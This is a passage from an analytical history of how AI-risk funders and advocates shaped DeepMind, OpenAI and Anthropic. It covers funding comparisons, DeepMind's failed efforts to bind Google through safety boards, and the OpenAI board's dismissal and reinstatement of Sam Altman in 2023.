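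Those investors were probably also more patient. A venture capital firm would have wanted customers early, while Anthropic spent its first two years mainly on research and held back its first Claude model. If Anthropic had taken money from such firms in 2021, it might still have made the same choice, but it would have had to justify that choice to people who had invested for profit.

Anthropic's founders depended on the field for their motives even more than for their money. They left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety, and most of them had spent years among people who thought AI could be catastrophic. Without money from Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, a smaller Anthropic would probably still have appeared in 2021. But if the field had not existed from 2000 onward, it is hard to see why the same people would have left together or started a company with these aims.

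FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Anthropic lost its richest backer just as ChatGPT made large language models famous, and it turned to technology companies for funding. In the autumn of 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion.

### The field's money beside the companies'

| Year | People and funders close to the field | Technology companies | Company dollars per field dollar |
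|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel: about $2.25 million (DeepMind) | No large investment | None |
| 2014 | No large investment | Google: $600 million to buy DeepMind | No field money to compare |
| 2017 and 2018 | Open Philanthropy: $20 million (OpenAI) | No large investment | None |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy: $10 million (OpenAI) | Microsoft: $1 billion (OpenAI) | 100 |
| 2021 | Round led by Tallinn: $124 million (Anthropic) | Microsoft: about $2 billion (OpenAI) | 16 |
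| 2022 | Round led by Bankman-Fried: $580 million (Anthropic) | No large investment | None |
| 2023 | No large investment | Microsoft: about $10 billion (OpenAI); Amazon: up to $4 billion; Google: up to $2 billion (both Anthropic) | No field money to compare |

The table spreads Open Philanthropy's grant evenly over its three years. It leaves out some smaller deals around the start of 2023, and Musk's $38 million because the yearly amounts are not public. The Microsoft figures for 2021 and 2023 come from press reports because Microsoft did not announce them. The 2023 totals are promised amounts, which the companies meant to pay over several years and partly in computing time. Google's $600 million went to DeepMind's shareholders rather than into its research.

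Including Musk's donations, the field and its allies put about $774 million into the three labs. Microsoft put about $13 billion into OpenAI, 17 times as much. In 2023, Microsoft, Amazon and Google promised 21 times the field's total. Three-quarters of the field's money came from a single round led by Bankman-Fried. Excluding that round, the companies' 2023 promises were 82 times what the field had invested or given since 2010.

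OpenAI's funding shifted suddenly from donations to investment. Microsoft's first investment, in July 2019, was seven and a half times all the donations OpenAI received in five years. By then OpenAI could offer investors a return, which a charity cannot. According to Fortune (2019), its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with any profit beyond that going to the non-profit.

These ratios show fairly well whose money the labs depended on in a given year, but they are a poor guide to whether the field made the labs possible, because a small sum can matter a great deal when nobody else will pay. Thiel's £1.4 million was worth more to DeepMind in 2010 than an extra £1.4 million would have been to Google's research budget in any year since. Investors like Microsoft also put money in only after the labs had impressed them with work that earlier backers had paid for.

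### The labs that might have taken their place

Somebody would have built large AI models without the field. Google and Facebook had set up AI labs for their own reasons, and these had far more computing power than OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. Google researchers also published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. Another rival to Google would probably have appeared eventually, because billionaires who didn't fear extinction could still have disliked leaving such a valuable technology to Google.

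Such a rival might have come later, though, and its founders might have had different aims. Google and Facebook had the chips in 2017, but neither had organised its research around a public goal of building AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI had, when most scientists thought the idea was silly. Their early successes drew staff and investors who might otherwise have waited for more proof. If the field led to either company being founded even two years earlier, it probably sped up the competition that followed, but it also put people who took the danger seriously in charge.

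The later foundings also depended on the earlier ones. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because Google owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI. If DeepMind had started later or remained small, Musk might have had less to fear in 2015. A little help for DeepMind in 2010 could therefore have had large effects by 2021. It could also have made almost no difference, since Google had its own AI lab by 2011 and might have frightened Musk even without DeepMind.

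The field probably contributed least to DeepMind. Hassabis was determined to start the company, and the field helped him do it sooner. At OpenAI, the field provided much of Musk's motive and about half of the donations. If OpenAI had been founded without these, it would have had less money and perhaps been more openly commercial from the beginning. Anthropic would probably not have existed without the field.

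Better records could change these judgements. For DeepMind, the most useful record would be a list of the investors Hassabis approached in 2010 and their replies. If several had offered similar sums, Yudkowsky's introduction mattered little. Musk's messages from 2012 to 2014 could show whether anyone from the field had reached him before he tried to buy DeepMind. For OpenAI, monthly cash balances from 2017 and 2018, and any offers it turned down, would show how many more months it could operate because of Open Philanthropy's money. Anthropic's founders know which other investors they talked to in 2021, how much those investors would have invested, and how soon they wanted a product.

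## Whether safety boards could bind DeepMind's owner

When Google bought DeepMind, it gained final control over anything the lab built. The founders spent about seven years trying to limit that control, first with a safety board and later by trying to separate the company from Google. They shared many of the AI-risk researchers' fears and ran the lab from day to day, so they had a better chance of binding Google than any outside researcher.

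### What Google promised in 2014

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of the lab's technology. Jaan Tallinn, one of DeepMind's investors, has said that this promise influenced the choice of buyer. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of a recent history of DeepMind, Hassabis turned down Facebook's higher offer because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, while Musk's ability to raise the money looked doubtful. The reviewer found conflicting accounts of whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more autonomy.

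The founders' bargaining position was strongest in the weeks before the sale, when they had other bidders and DeepMind would stay independent if talks with Google failed. In every later negotiation, Google already owned the company and would keep it if talks failed.

A promise from a parent company to its own subsidiary is also hard to enforce. A sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, so if DeepMind had taken Google to court, Google could have appointed new directors to drop the case. The promise could bind Google only if someone outside the company, such as a trust or DeepMind's former shareholders, had the right to enforce it. Neither company published the terms, so the public can't check whether anyone had that right.

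Hodson reported in 2019 that the agreement went further than people had thought, and gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The clause would have mattered only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and Google would have had a strong reason to say that it didn't. Until then Google could use DeepMind's research as it liked. Nobody at either company claimed to have built AGI by 2023, so even an enforceable clause would have changed nothing in the period.

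DeepMind would not say who sat on the board. Within days of the sale, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what DeepMind was so worried about that it had insisted on one. They couldn't tell whether it was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to prevent extinction. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute praised Google's decision, although he could not examine the board's members or powers. He also called attention to nearer dangers, such as rapid job losses and mass surveillance. Secrecy also weakened the members, because a resignation in protest puts little pressure on a company if the public never knew that the person was a member.

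### The meeting at SpaceX

The fullest account of what happened next is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the book the LessWrong reviewer discussed. His account of the struggle with Google first appeared in the magazine Colossus in March 2026. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, also talked to collaborators and critics. He is therefore a good guide to what Hassabis wanted, but his account of why Google's executives acted as they did calls for more caution.

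The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn heard DeepMind's plans there, and four months later both were backing OpenAI. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited the two men in good faith and that they used what they heard to "double-cross him".

Musk had already accepted Altman's plan for a rival lab when he attended the meeting. This makes his conflict of interest worse, but it weakens part of the accusation, because the meeting can't have given him the idea. At most, he learned something there that made him more determined or helped OpenAI compete.

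Musk, the most famous outsider at the SpaceX meeting, was a poor choice in other ways. He was still bitter about losing DeepMind to Google. He had also fallen out with Larry Page, who then ran Google, the company under supervision, over whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. Page thought it was "speciesist" to worry about this. They argued about it late one night at Musk's birthday party in California's Napa Valley in July 2015, a month before the meeting, according to The New York Times (2023), which spoke to two of the guests.

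Nobody is known to have vetoed anything at the board's meeting at SpaceX, and DeepMind had little leverage over Google if Google ignored the board's advice. The board failed because of the choice of members. Outsiders needed to know a great deal about AI to judge DeepMind's plans, and being rich or famous helped them stand up to Google. In 2015, many of the people who met both conditions might want to start their own AI labs.

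Researchers would have been safer choices, and the founders already knew several. The Future of Life Institute's published list of participants at its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico includes all three DeepMind founders, Google's top lawyer Kent Walker, Musk, Bostrom, Ord and Tallinn. Bostrom and Ord were not building labs of their own, but Google also had less reason to fear them. Belonging to the field did not guarantee lasting independence either. Ilya Sutskever attended the same conference and co-founded OpenAI that year, and Tallinn later led the first investment in Anthropic.

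### Three seats each

After the SpaceX meeting, the founders looked for a structure that gave outsiders formal power. Google had announced that August that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet. The founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

A majority on such a board is five votes, so DeepMind and Alphabet would each need two of the three independents to win. If all three sided with DeepMind, Alphabet would lose six to three, and an owner that can lose a vote about its own subsidiary has given up real control. The result depends heavily on who chooses the independents. If each is equally likely to support either side, DeepMind wins half the time. But if Alphabet can install one who always votes its way, DeepMind needs both of the others and wins only a quarter of the time.

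If the three members from DeepMind were its managers, they would also have been in an awkward position, since Alphabet could promote or dismiss them. Alphabet would then have had some hold over six of the nine members. The board could bind Alphabet only if Alphabet had no power to abolish it. The founders needed that protection more than a fair number of seats, although the seats were easier to put in writing.

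In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal's main points. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected. *Book review* describes serious tension between him and Hassabis around 2017. To the reviewer, Pichai sounded short-sighted about what AI could become, while Google's founders understood this better but were no longer active enough in the company to outweigh him.

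Pichai may have thought safety important and still objected, because he was responsible for Google's products and a board that Alphabet didn't control might one day stop him using research that his company had paid for. DeepMind's founders had made their original deal when Page ran Google. By 2016 they needed the agreement of Pichai, who had not made that deal and would bear much of the burden of keeping it.

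DeepMind could have threatened to stop helping with Google's products, but losing that help would have had little effect on Google. DeepMind's research had lowered energy costs in Google's data centres and improved battery life on Android phones. Techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of a Verge report, calls the financial benefits of this work unclear. Most of DeepMind's value to Google lay in what it might produce later, so DeepMind's managers had little to withhold at the time.

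### Project Mario

The founders then prepared a stronger threat. Under the codename Project Mario, they planned to raise $5 billion and leave Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* summarises Mallaby's account that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, and that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to let DeepMind go. Hoffman was one of the two guests whose conduct after the SpaceX meeting had angered Hassabis, so the founders' decision to approach him suggests that few people could pledge that much.

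Hoffman's pledge was a fifth of the $5 billion they wanted, which was more than eight times what Google had paid for DeepMind. The company lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted about a year and a half, and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. The money would probably have run out sooner, because the annual loss had grown by about 70% since 2017.

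The main problem was that DeepMind's managers could not sell or free the company, because Google owned its shares and, through them, its code and patents. More money would not have solved this. The managers' only real threat was to resign and take as many researchers as possible with them, which could have hurt Google badly. Anthropic's founders did something similar to OpenAI a few years later, and their first two funding rounds together raised less than the billion Hoffman alone had offered DeepMind. It was therefore plausible that the managers could have used Hoffman's money to start a smaller DeepMind.

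But resigning would have defeated much of the purpose. The founders worried about one corporation controlling very powerful AI. If they had left with half the staff, Google would have kept the other half and everything the lab had built, but lost the managers who most wanted restraints. Their departure would also have added another competitor to the race. If Google's executives understood this, they had good reason to doubt that Hassabis would carry out the threat. He also had reason to hesitate because he disliked fundraising, which was partly why he had sold the company, and outside Google he would have had to do it all the time.

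In 2018, DeepMind and Alphabet agreed on new terms that promised DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss. Few other organisations could have promised so much to a lab with hardly any products of its own.

These terms also fell through. They would have given DeepMind money and independence, but DeepMind would have relied on Alphabet for its budget, so it would have been independent only while the payments continued. After three years of work by lawyers and bankers, Alphabet could still refuse to complete the deal and keep DeepMind, while the founders had no comparable fallback.

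Google's experience with outside advisers may have made it warier. In 2019 it set up a separate council to consider concerns about its own AI work, with eight planned members and four meetings planned for that year. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported that Google abolished the council after little more than a week because of a dispute over several of its members. The episode also showed how easily Google could get rid of a board it had created.

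### The talks end in 2021

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the negotiations were over, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal the next month. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profits among the options DeepMind's leaders had proposed. According to Techyes, people familiar with the plans said the founders thought no single company should control the AI they were working on. Google replied that such a structure made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind.

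Olson also reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work from then on. The founders had once proposed a board on which Alphabet would have only three of nine votes. Techyes notes that Olson's report did not mention what had become of the board from 2014.

A DeepMind spokesperson described the outcome more positively, telling The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". There was some truth in this. Axios credits Google's money with letting DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue. Perhaps Google gave them this freedom partly because it feared they would leave, in which case the threat of leaving gained them something even though the negotiations failed. But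 Google also had reason to leave a prestigious laboratory alone, and the freedom to choose research projects did not give DeepMind the power to stop Google from using the results.

### The founders' effort and the field's

Independent researchers had little part in these negotiations. The founders made the demands, and they or their lawyers wrote the proposals. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for a board, but he lacked the political skill to get what he wanted. In December 2019, more than a year before the talks ended, he announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

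The field's contribution came earlier and was mostly intellectual. Legg had argued with Yudkowsky about safe AI before DeepMind existed. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safety. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world in which a single body makes the most important decisions. Hassabis imagined gathering the best scientists in a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence carefully. Under such a plan it matters who controls the centre, so the founders' demand for a board follows naturally from it.

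The belief that AI would be safest if one project had the best people and the most computing power also made DeepMind easier to buy. Joining Google, the company with the most computers, looked like progress toward that goal. OpenAI's founding ended any hope of a single project, but Google still owned DeepMind, which had accepted the sale partly because of that hope.

People believed that Tallinn and Thiel, both investors from the field, had helped bring about Google's 2014 promise, and Tallinn's own account fits this. After the sale closed, neither had any shares in DeepMind with which to press Google to keep the promise. In 2017 DeepMind started a research unit on ethics and society and named Bostrom as an adviser, but DeepMind's owner had no duty to consider his advice.

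DeepMind accepted outside scrutiny of its work in hospitals. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* makes the case for such arrangements, and its writer had worked with DeepMind Health. He argued that laws set only a minimum standard and that companies need a reason to do better. This is a sensible defence of outside review for a company that is willing to improve. DeepMind's founders were willing, but they needed something that would constrain Google whenever Google was unwilling.

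### Influence from inside

Hassabis later came to believe that influence must come from inside the company, and the change in his role after ChatGPT helps explain why. He had lost the fight for independence, but in April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put him in charge of both, so he now ran most of Google's AI research. He told Mallaby at about that time that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Google DeepMind (2023) said the merger would speed up its progress and help it develop more capable systems safely.

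Hassabis had more leverage over Google at the time of the merger than at any point since the sale, because Google was afraid of falling behind and investors were eager to fund new labs. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* repeats a report by The Information that he had considered leaving before the merger. There is no public sign that he used this leverage to ask again for an independent board. Competition had made him more valuable to Google, but it also meant that he and Pichai both had more to lose from any restraint.

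Later disputes over military work give some idea of what insiders could achieve. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the company removed this promise from its public principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

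In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, who worked on safety at DeepMind and writes online as turntrout, described trying to change the deal before Google signed it. He wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, including a review body, and hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign. Dean did not champion the proposal. Turner then wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to send it to two senior policy staff. He says they neglected it until Google had signed. He resigned in June. Turner pointed out that Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind had themselves signed FLI's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

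Military contracts were not the main danger DeepMind's founders had in mind in 2014, and Turner could not see what Hassabis said to Pichai in private. Hassabis may have objected to the deal and lost, or he may have thought it acceptable. This is a general weakness of influence from inside, because outsiders can't distinguish an insider who quietly lost an argument from one who never made it. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). The man who took over running the lab day to day reports directly to Pichai.

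## Whether board seats gave control of OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google to accept a board that it could not overrule. OpenAI had such a board from the start, and its directors answered only to the courts and to the state officials who supervise charities. People linked to AI-risk research held seats on that board from 2017 until November 2023, when two of them helped dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and both left the board.

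### The Charter and the capped-profit company

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that set out how it would pursue its mission. OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, meaning a duty to put humanity's interests before its own.

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to separate agreements.

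OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success. A rival had no way to demand help, and managers who wanted to keep competing could easily have argued that it didn't meet these conditions. So the promise to stop competing and help depended on directors who were prepared to insist on it. The Charter also gave managers a reason to keep racing, since it committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities because safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

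People in the field had worried about such a race for years, as Scott Alexander did when OpenAI was founded. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI adopted the Charter, but his part in the clause is unknown because OpenAI credits feedback from people inside and outside the organisation without naming them.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a company called OpenAI LP to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need (OpenAI, 2019). It was a limited partnership. Investors and employees were the limited partners, and the non-profit ran the business as the general partner. The company's first obligation was to the Charter, and everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

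The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so Khosla's $50 million could have earned at most $5 billion. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on questions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI later said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

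Formally, a few outsiders with no financial stake could dismiss the chief executive, stop a product or refuse to pay investors. But most of the staff now worked for the company, and the company needed outside capital. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it would focus exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to leave the question of how to make a return until after it had created safe AGI. But it started selling access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020. By 2023 it had changed the cap on investors' returns so that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. People from the AI-risk field sat on the board throughout, but how they voted on these changes is not public.

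### Two votes on the board

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined Karnofsky on the board in November 2018. She later became a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of effective altruism's main organisations. Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife and brother-in-law quit OpenAI to start Anthropic. That September, OpenAI appointed Helen Toner to the board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and then moved to a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded.

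Little is known about what Karnofsky achieved in his four years on the board. In the forum discussion of his seat, one contributor remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, mentioning that it had led to positive changes. Cotra apparently didn't regret the decision, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing the changes. This is a second-hand memory of a remark by someone who worked for the funder. It suggests that Open Philanthropy thought the seat had been useful, but outsiders can't check whether it was.

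The clearest disagreement on record came in 2017, when Karnofsky was reportedly annoyed at the plan for a for-profit arm. OpenAI created that arm two years later, while he was still a director. He may have helped secure the cap on profits and the non-profit's control in return for accepting it. But other directors may just as well have wanted both, since OpenAI's founders had said since 2015 that AGI should benefit everyone.

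The field never held more than two votes, as far as the public lists of directors show:

| Date | Directors | Votes for a majority | Directors linked to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 5 | Karnofsky, McCauley |
| End of 2022 | 9 | 5 | McCauley, Toner |
| 16 November 2023 | 6 | 4 | McCauley, Toner |
| 29 November 2023 | 3 | 2 | None |

Between the end of 2022 and the crisis, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left OpenAI's board, and nobody replaced them. In a law-review article about the crisis, Fan and Nguyen list the six remaining members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The departures raised the field's share of the votes from 22% to 33%, although it had not gained a seat.

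Those departures made Altman's dismissal possible. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, taken in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever, the company's chief scientist at the time of the dismissal, had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but could do nothing until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. The four directors who eventually voted against Altman would have been one vote short of a majority on the nine-member board of 2022.

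### The complaints about Altman

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the three directors who did not work at OpenAI, probably at D'Angelo's request. He accused Altman of consistently lying and of setting his executives against one another, and recommended firing him. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

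Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people he named as witnesses, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One section accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed review by the company's deployment safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

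This was little preparation for dismissing the head of a famous company, but it doesn't make the charges false. Murati later repeated some of them under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by standing by his old complaints.

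The two directors from the field have since given their own reasons. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reproduces a May 2024 podcast interview in which Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. She said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that she repeated the point about ChatGPT under oath, testifying that she was used to the board not being informed about things.

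McCauley gave a similar account under oath. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described lies, resistance to oversight, complaints from senior staff, and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. When she joined the board, she thought it could resist pressure from investors. By 2023 she doubted that it was really overseeing the company, and she expected the stakes for safety to rise a lot.

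Altman rejects all this. At the trial he called himself honest and trustworthy, blamed misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled people, he said he wasn't aware of their testimony but disagreed with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, also defended him, writing in 2024 that ChatGPT had been released as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Their account makes the failure to mention ChatGPT look less sinister, but the directors still had to learn from social media about a product that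 changed their company.

A separate dispute had put Toner's board seat at risk. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman tried to have her removed from the board, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point told Altman he would support asking her to leave. If Altman had replaced her with an ally, the other three directors who later voted him out would have had only half the votes and could not have removed him.

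### Five days in November

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The board announced this the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work. The four directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as the company's president.

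OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought that destroying the company that week would "definitely" not be consistent with the mission.

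That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's own commitments, since it had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited about the proposal, but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was very unhappy about the proposal, and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. In a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner said that this was false, that she had not made the call happen and that the others had not supported a merger.

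Messages that lawyers produced for the trial are the best record of how the board lost control. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours, beginning on the Sunday evening. Altman offered to walk away if that would help. Murati told him that the directors were convinced he had to go and wanted a new chief executive that night. The directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and issued a statement standing by their decision to remove Altman.

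Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had meanwhile offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 employees, over 90% of the staff, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reversed itself. Murati's name came first, although the board had acted partly on her complaints. Toner testified that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that her own choice would influence the outcome. By the Monday morning Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, had signed too.

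Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. He formally resumed his job eight days later, when OpenAI (2023) announced an initial board of Taylor (a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce), Summers (a former US treasury secretary) and D'Angelo. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever had said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

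The old directors won some terms. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and the new board commissioned an outside review. The law firm WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. The firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Taylor added that the directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Altman regained his seat in March 2024, less than four months after his return.

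### How far AI risk was the cause

The review concluded that the decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or statements to investors and customers. Many people had assumed at the time that his opponents wanted to slow AI down. Murati, whose complaints contributed to the memo, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Two of the four votes to remove him came from D'Angelo, who had no known ties to the AI-risk field, and Sutskever, who worried a great deal about AI risk but complained mainly about lies and office politics.

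However, the board's main job was to make sure that OpenAI, which it believed might build the most dangerous technology in history, did so safely. It could not do that job if the chief executive misled it. Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about non-profit governance. He was asked to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be harmless. Musk's lawyers supplied that account, and Sutskever had admitted that he didn't know it to be true. But the example explains how directors could honestly say that they removed Altman over his lack of candour and also care mostly about safety.

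One of Murati's texts to Altman hints at a more direct motive. She told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". The text is weak evidence, because she wrote it late at night and was reporting the views of people she was by then working against, but it is consistent with Toner's reply to the executives.

How much influence the field's directors had depends on what another board would have done. Dismissing Altman took four votes out of six, so he would have kept his job if either Toner or McCauley had taken his side. Ordinary directors might also have dismissed a chief executive whom two of his most senior colleagues called dishonest, but they would probably have talked to the main investor first and looked for a quieter arrangement. Lawfare observed that OpenAI's board included serious critics of rapid AI development, most notably Toner,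 unlike the usual group of technology enthusiasts. The field's directors were unusually willing to put the company at risk for its mission, which made the dismissal more likely and perhaps more abrupt.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 because three directors who were friendlier to him or less involved had left, Ilya Sutskever had written down his complaints about Altman, and the independent directors believed Sutskever. These events explain the timing much better than concern about AI risk does.

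### Why a legal majority was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed that the board could dismiss Altman, but the directors' power failed because they could not make employees stay. OpenAI's most valuable asset was a few hundred people who knew how to build its models, and Microsoft was offering all of them jobs with Altman, the boss they preferred. Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest investor and supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman.

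OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price if the company collapsed. But many employees also knew and liked Altman, and the board had given them no evidence against him.

Microsoft's offer also meant that the board could not stop OpenAI's work by its last resort, which was to refuse to give in and let the company collapse. Someone who thought OpenAI had become dangerous might have accepted its collapse if that had ended the work. But most of the staff would have gone to Microsoft, which already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and carried on under Altman. Microsoft had no Charter, no cap on profits and no non-profit board, so by holding out the directors would have given up all the restraints they were trying to protect.

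OpenAI's problem was almost the reverse of DeepMind's. The people with formal power wanted restraints, but the managers could leave and take nearly everything that mattered with them.

The directors caused some of the failure themselves. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. The directors put Murati in charge without first making sure she would defend the decision, and Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced it. If the board had given its reasons on the first day, with Murati and Sutskever publicly supporting it, fewer employees might have signed the letter, but Microsoft would still have controlled the computing power. A better-prepared board might have got a stronger compromise, such as keeping two of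 its own directors, but it would have had great difficulty keeping Altman out for good.

The directors had also allowed this dependence to grow. In 2023 the non-profit gave Microsoft a larger claim on the company's future revenue in return for another $10 billion, and Schizer testified that it did so without properly evaluating what it was giving up. Toner and McCauley were on the board at the time. They may have opposed the deal or been badly informed about it, but the board needed to protect its power before Microsoft's money arrived, and there is no public evidence that the field's directors tried to stop the deal.

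Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI and testified for Musk, said the company needed so much computing power for commercial products, but not necessarily for its mission. OpenAI had claimed since 2019 that the mission required it. Campbell also worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

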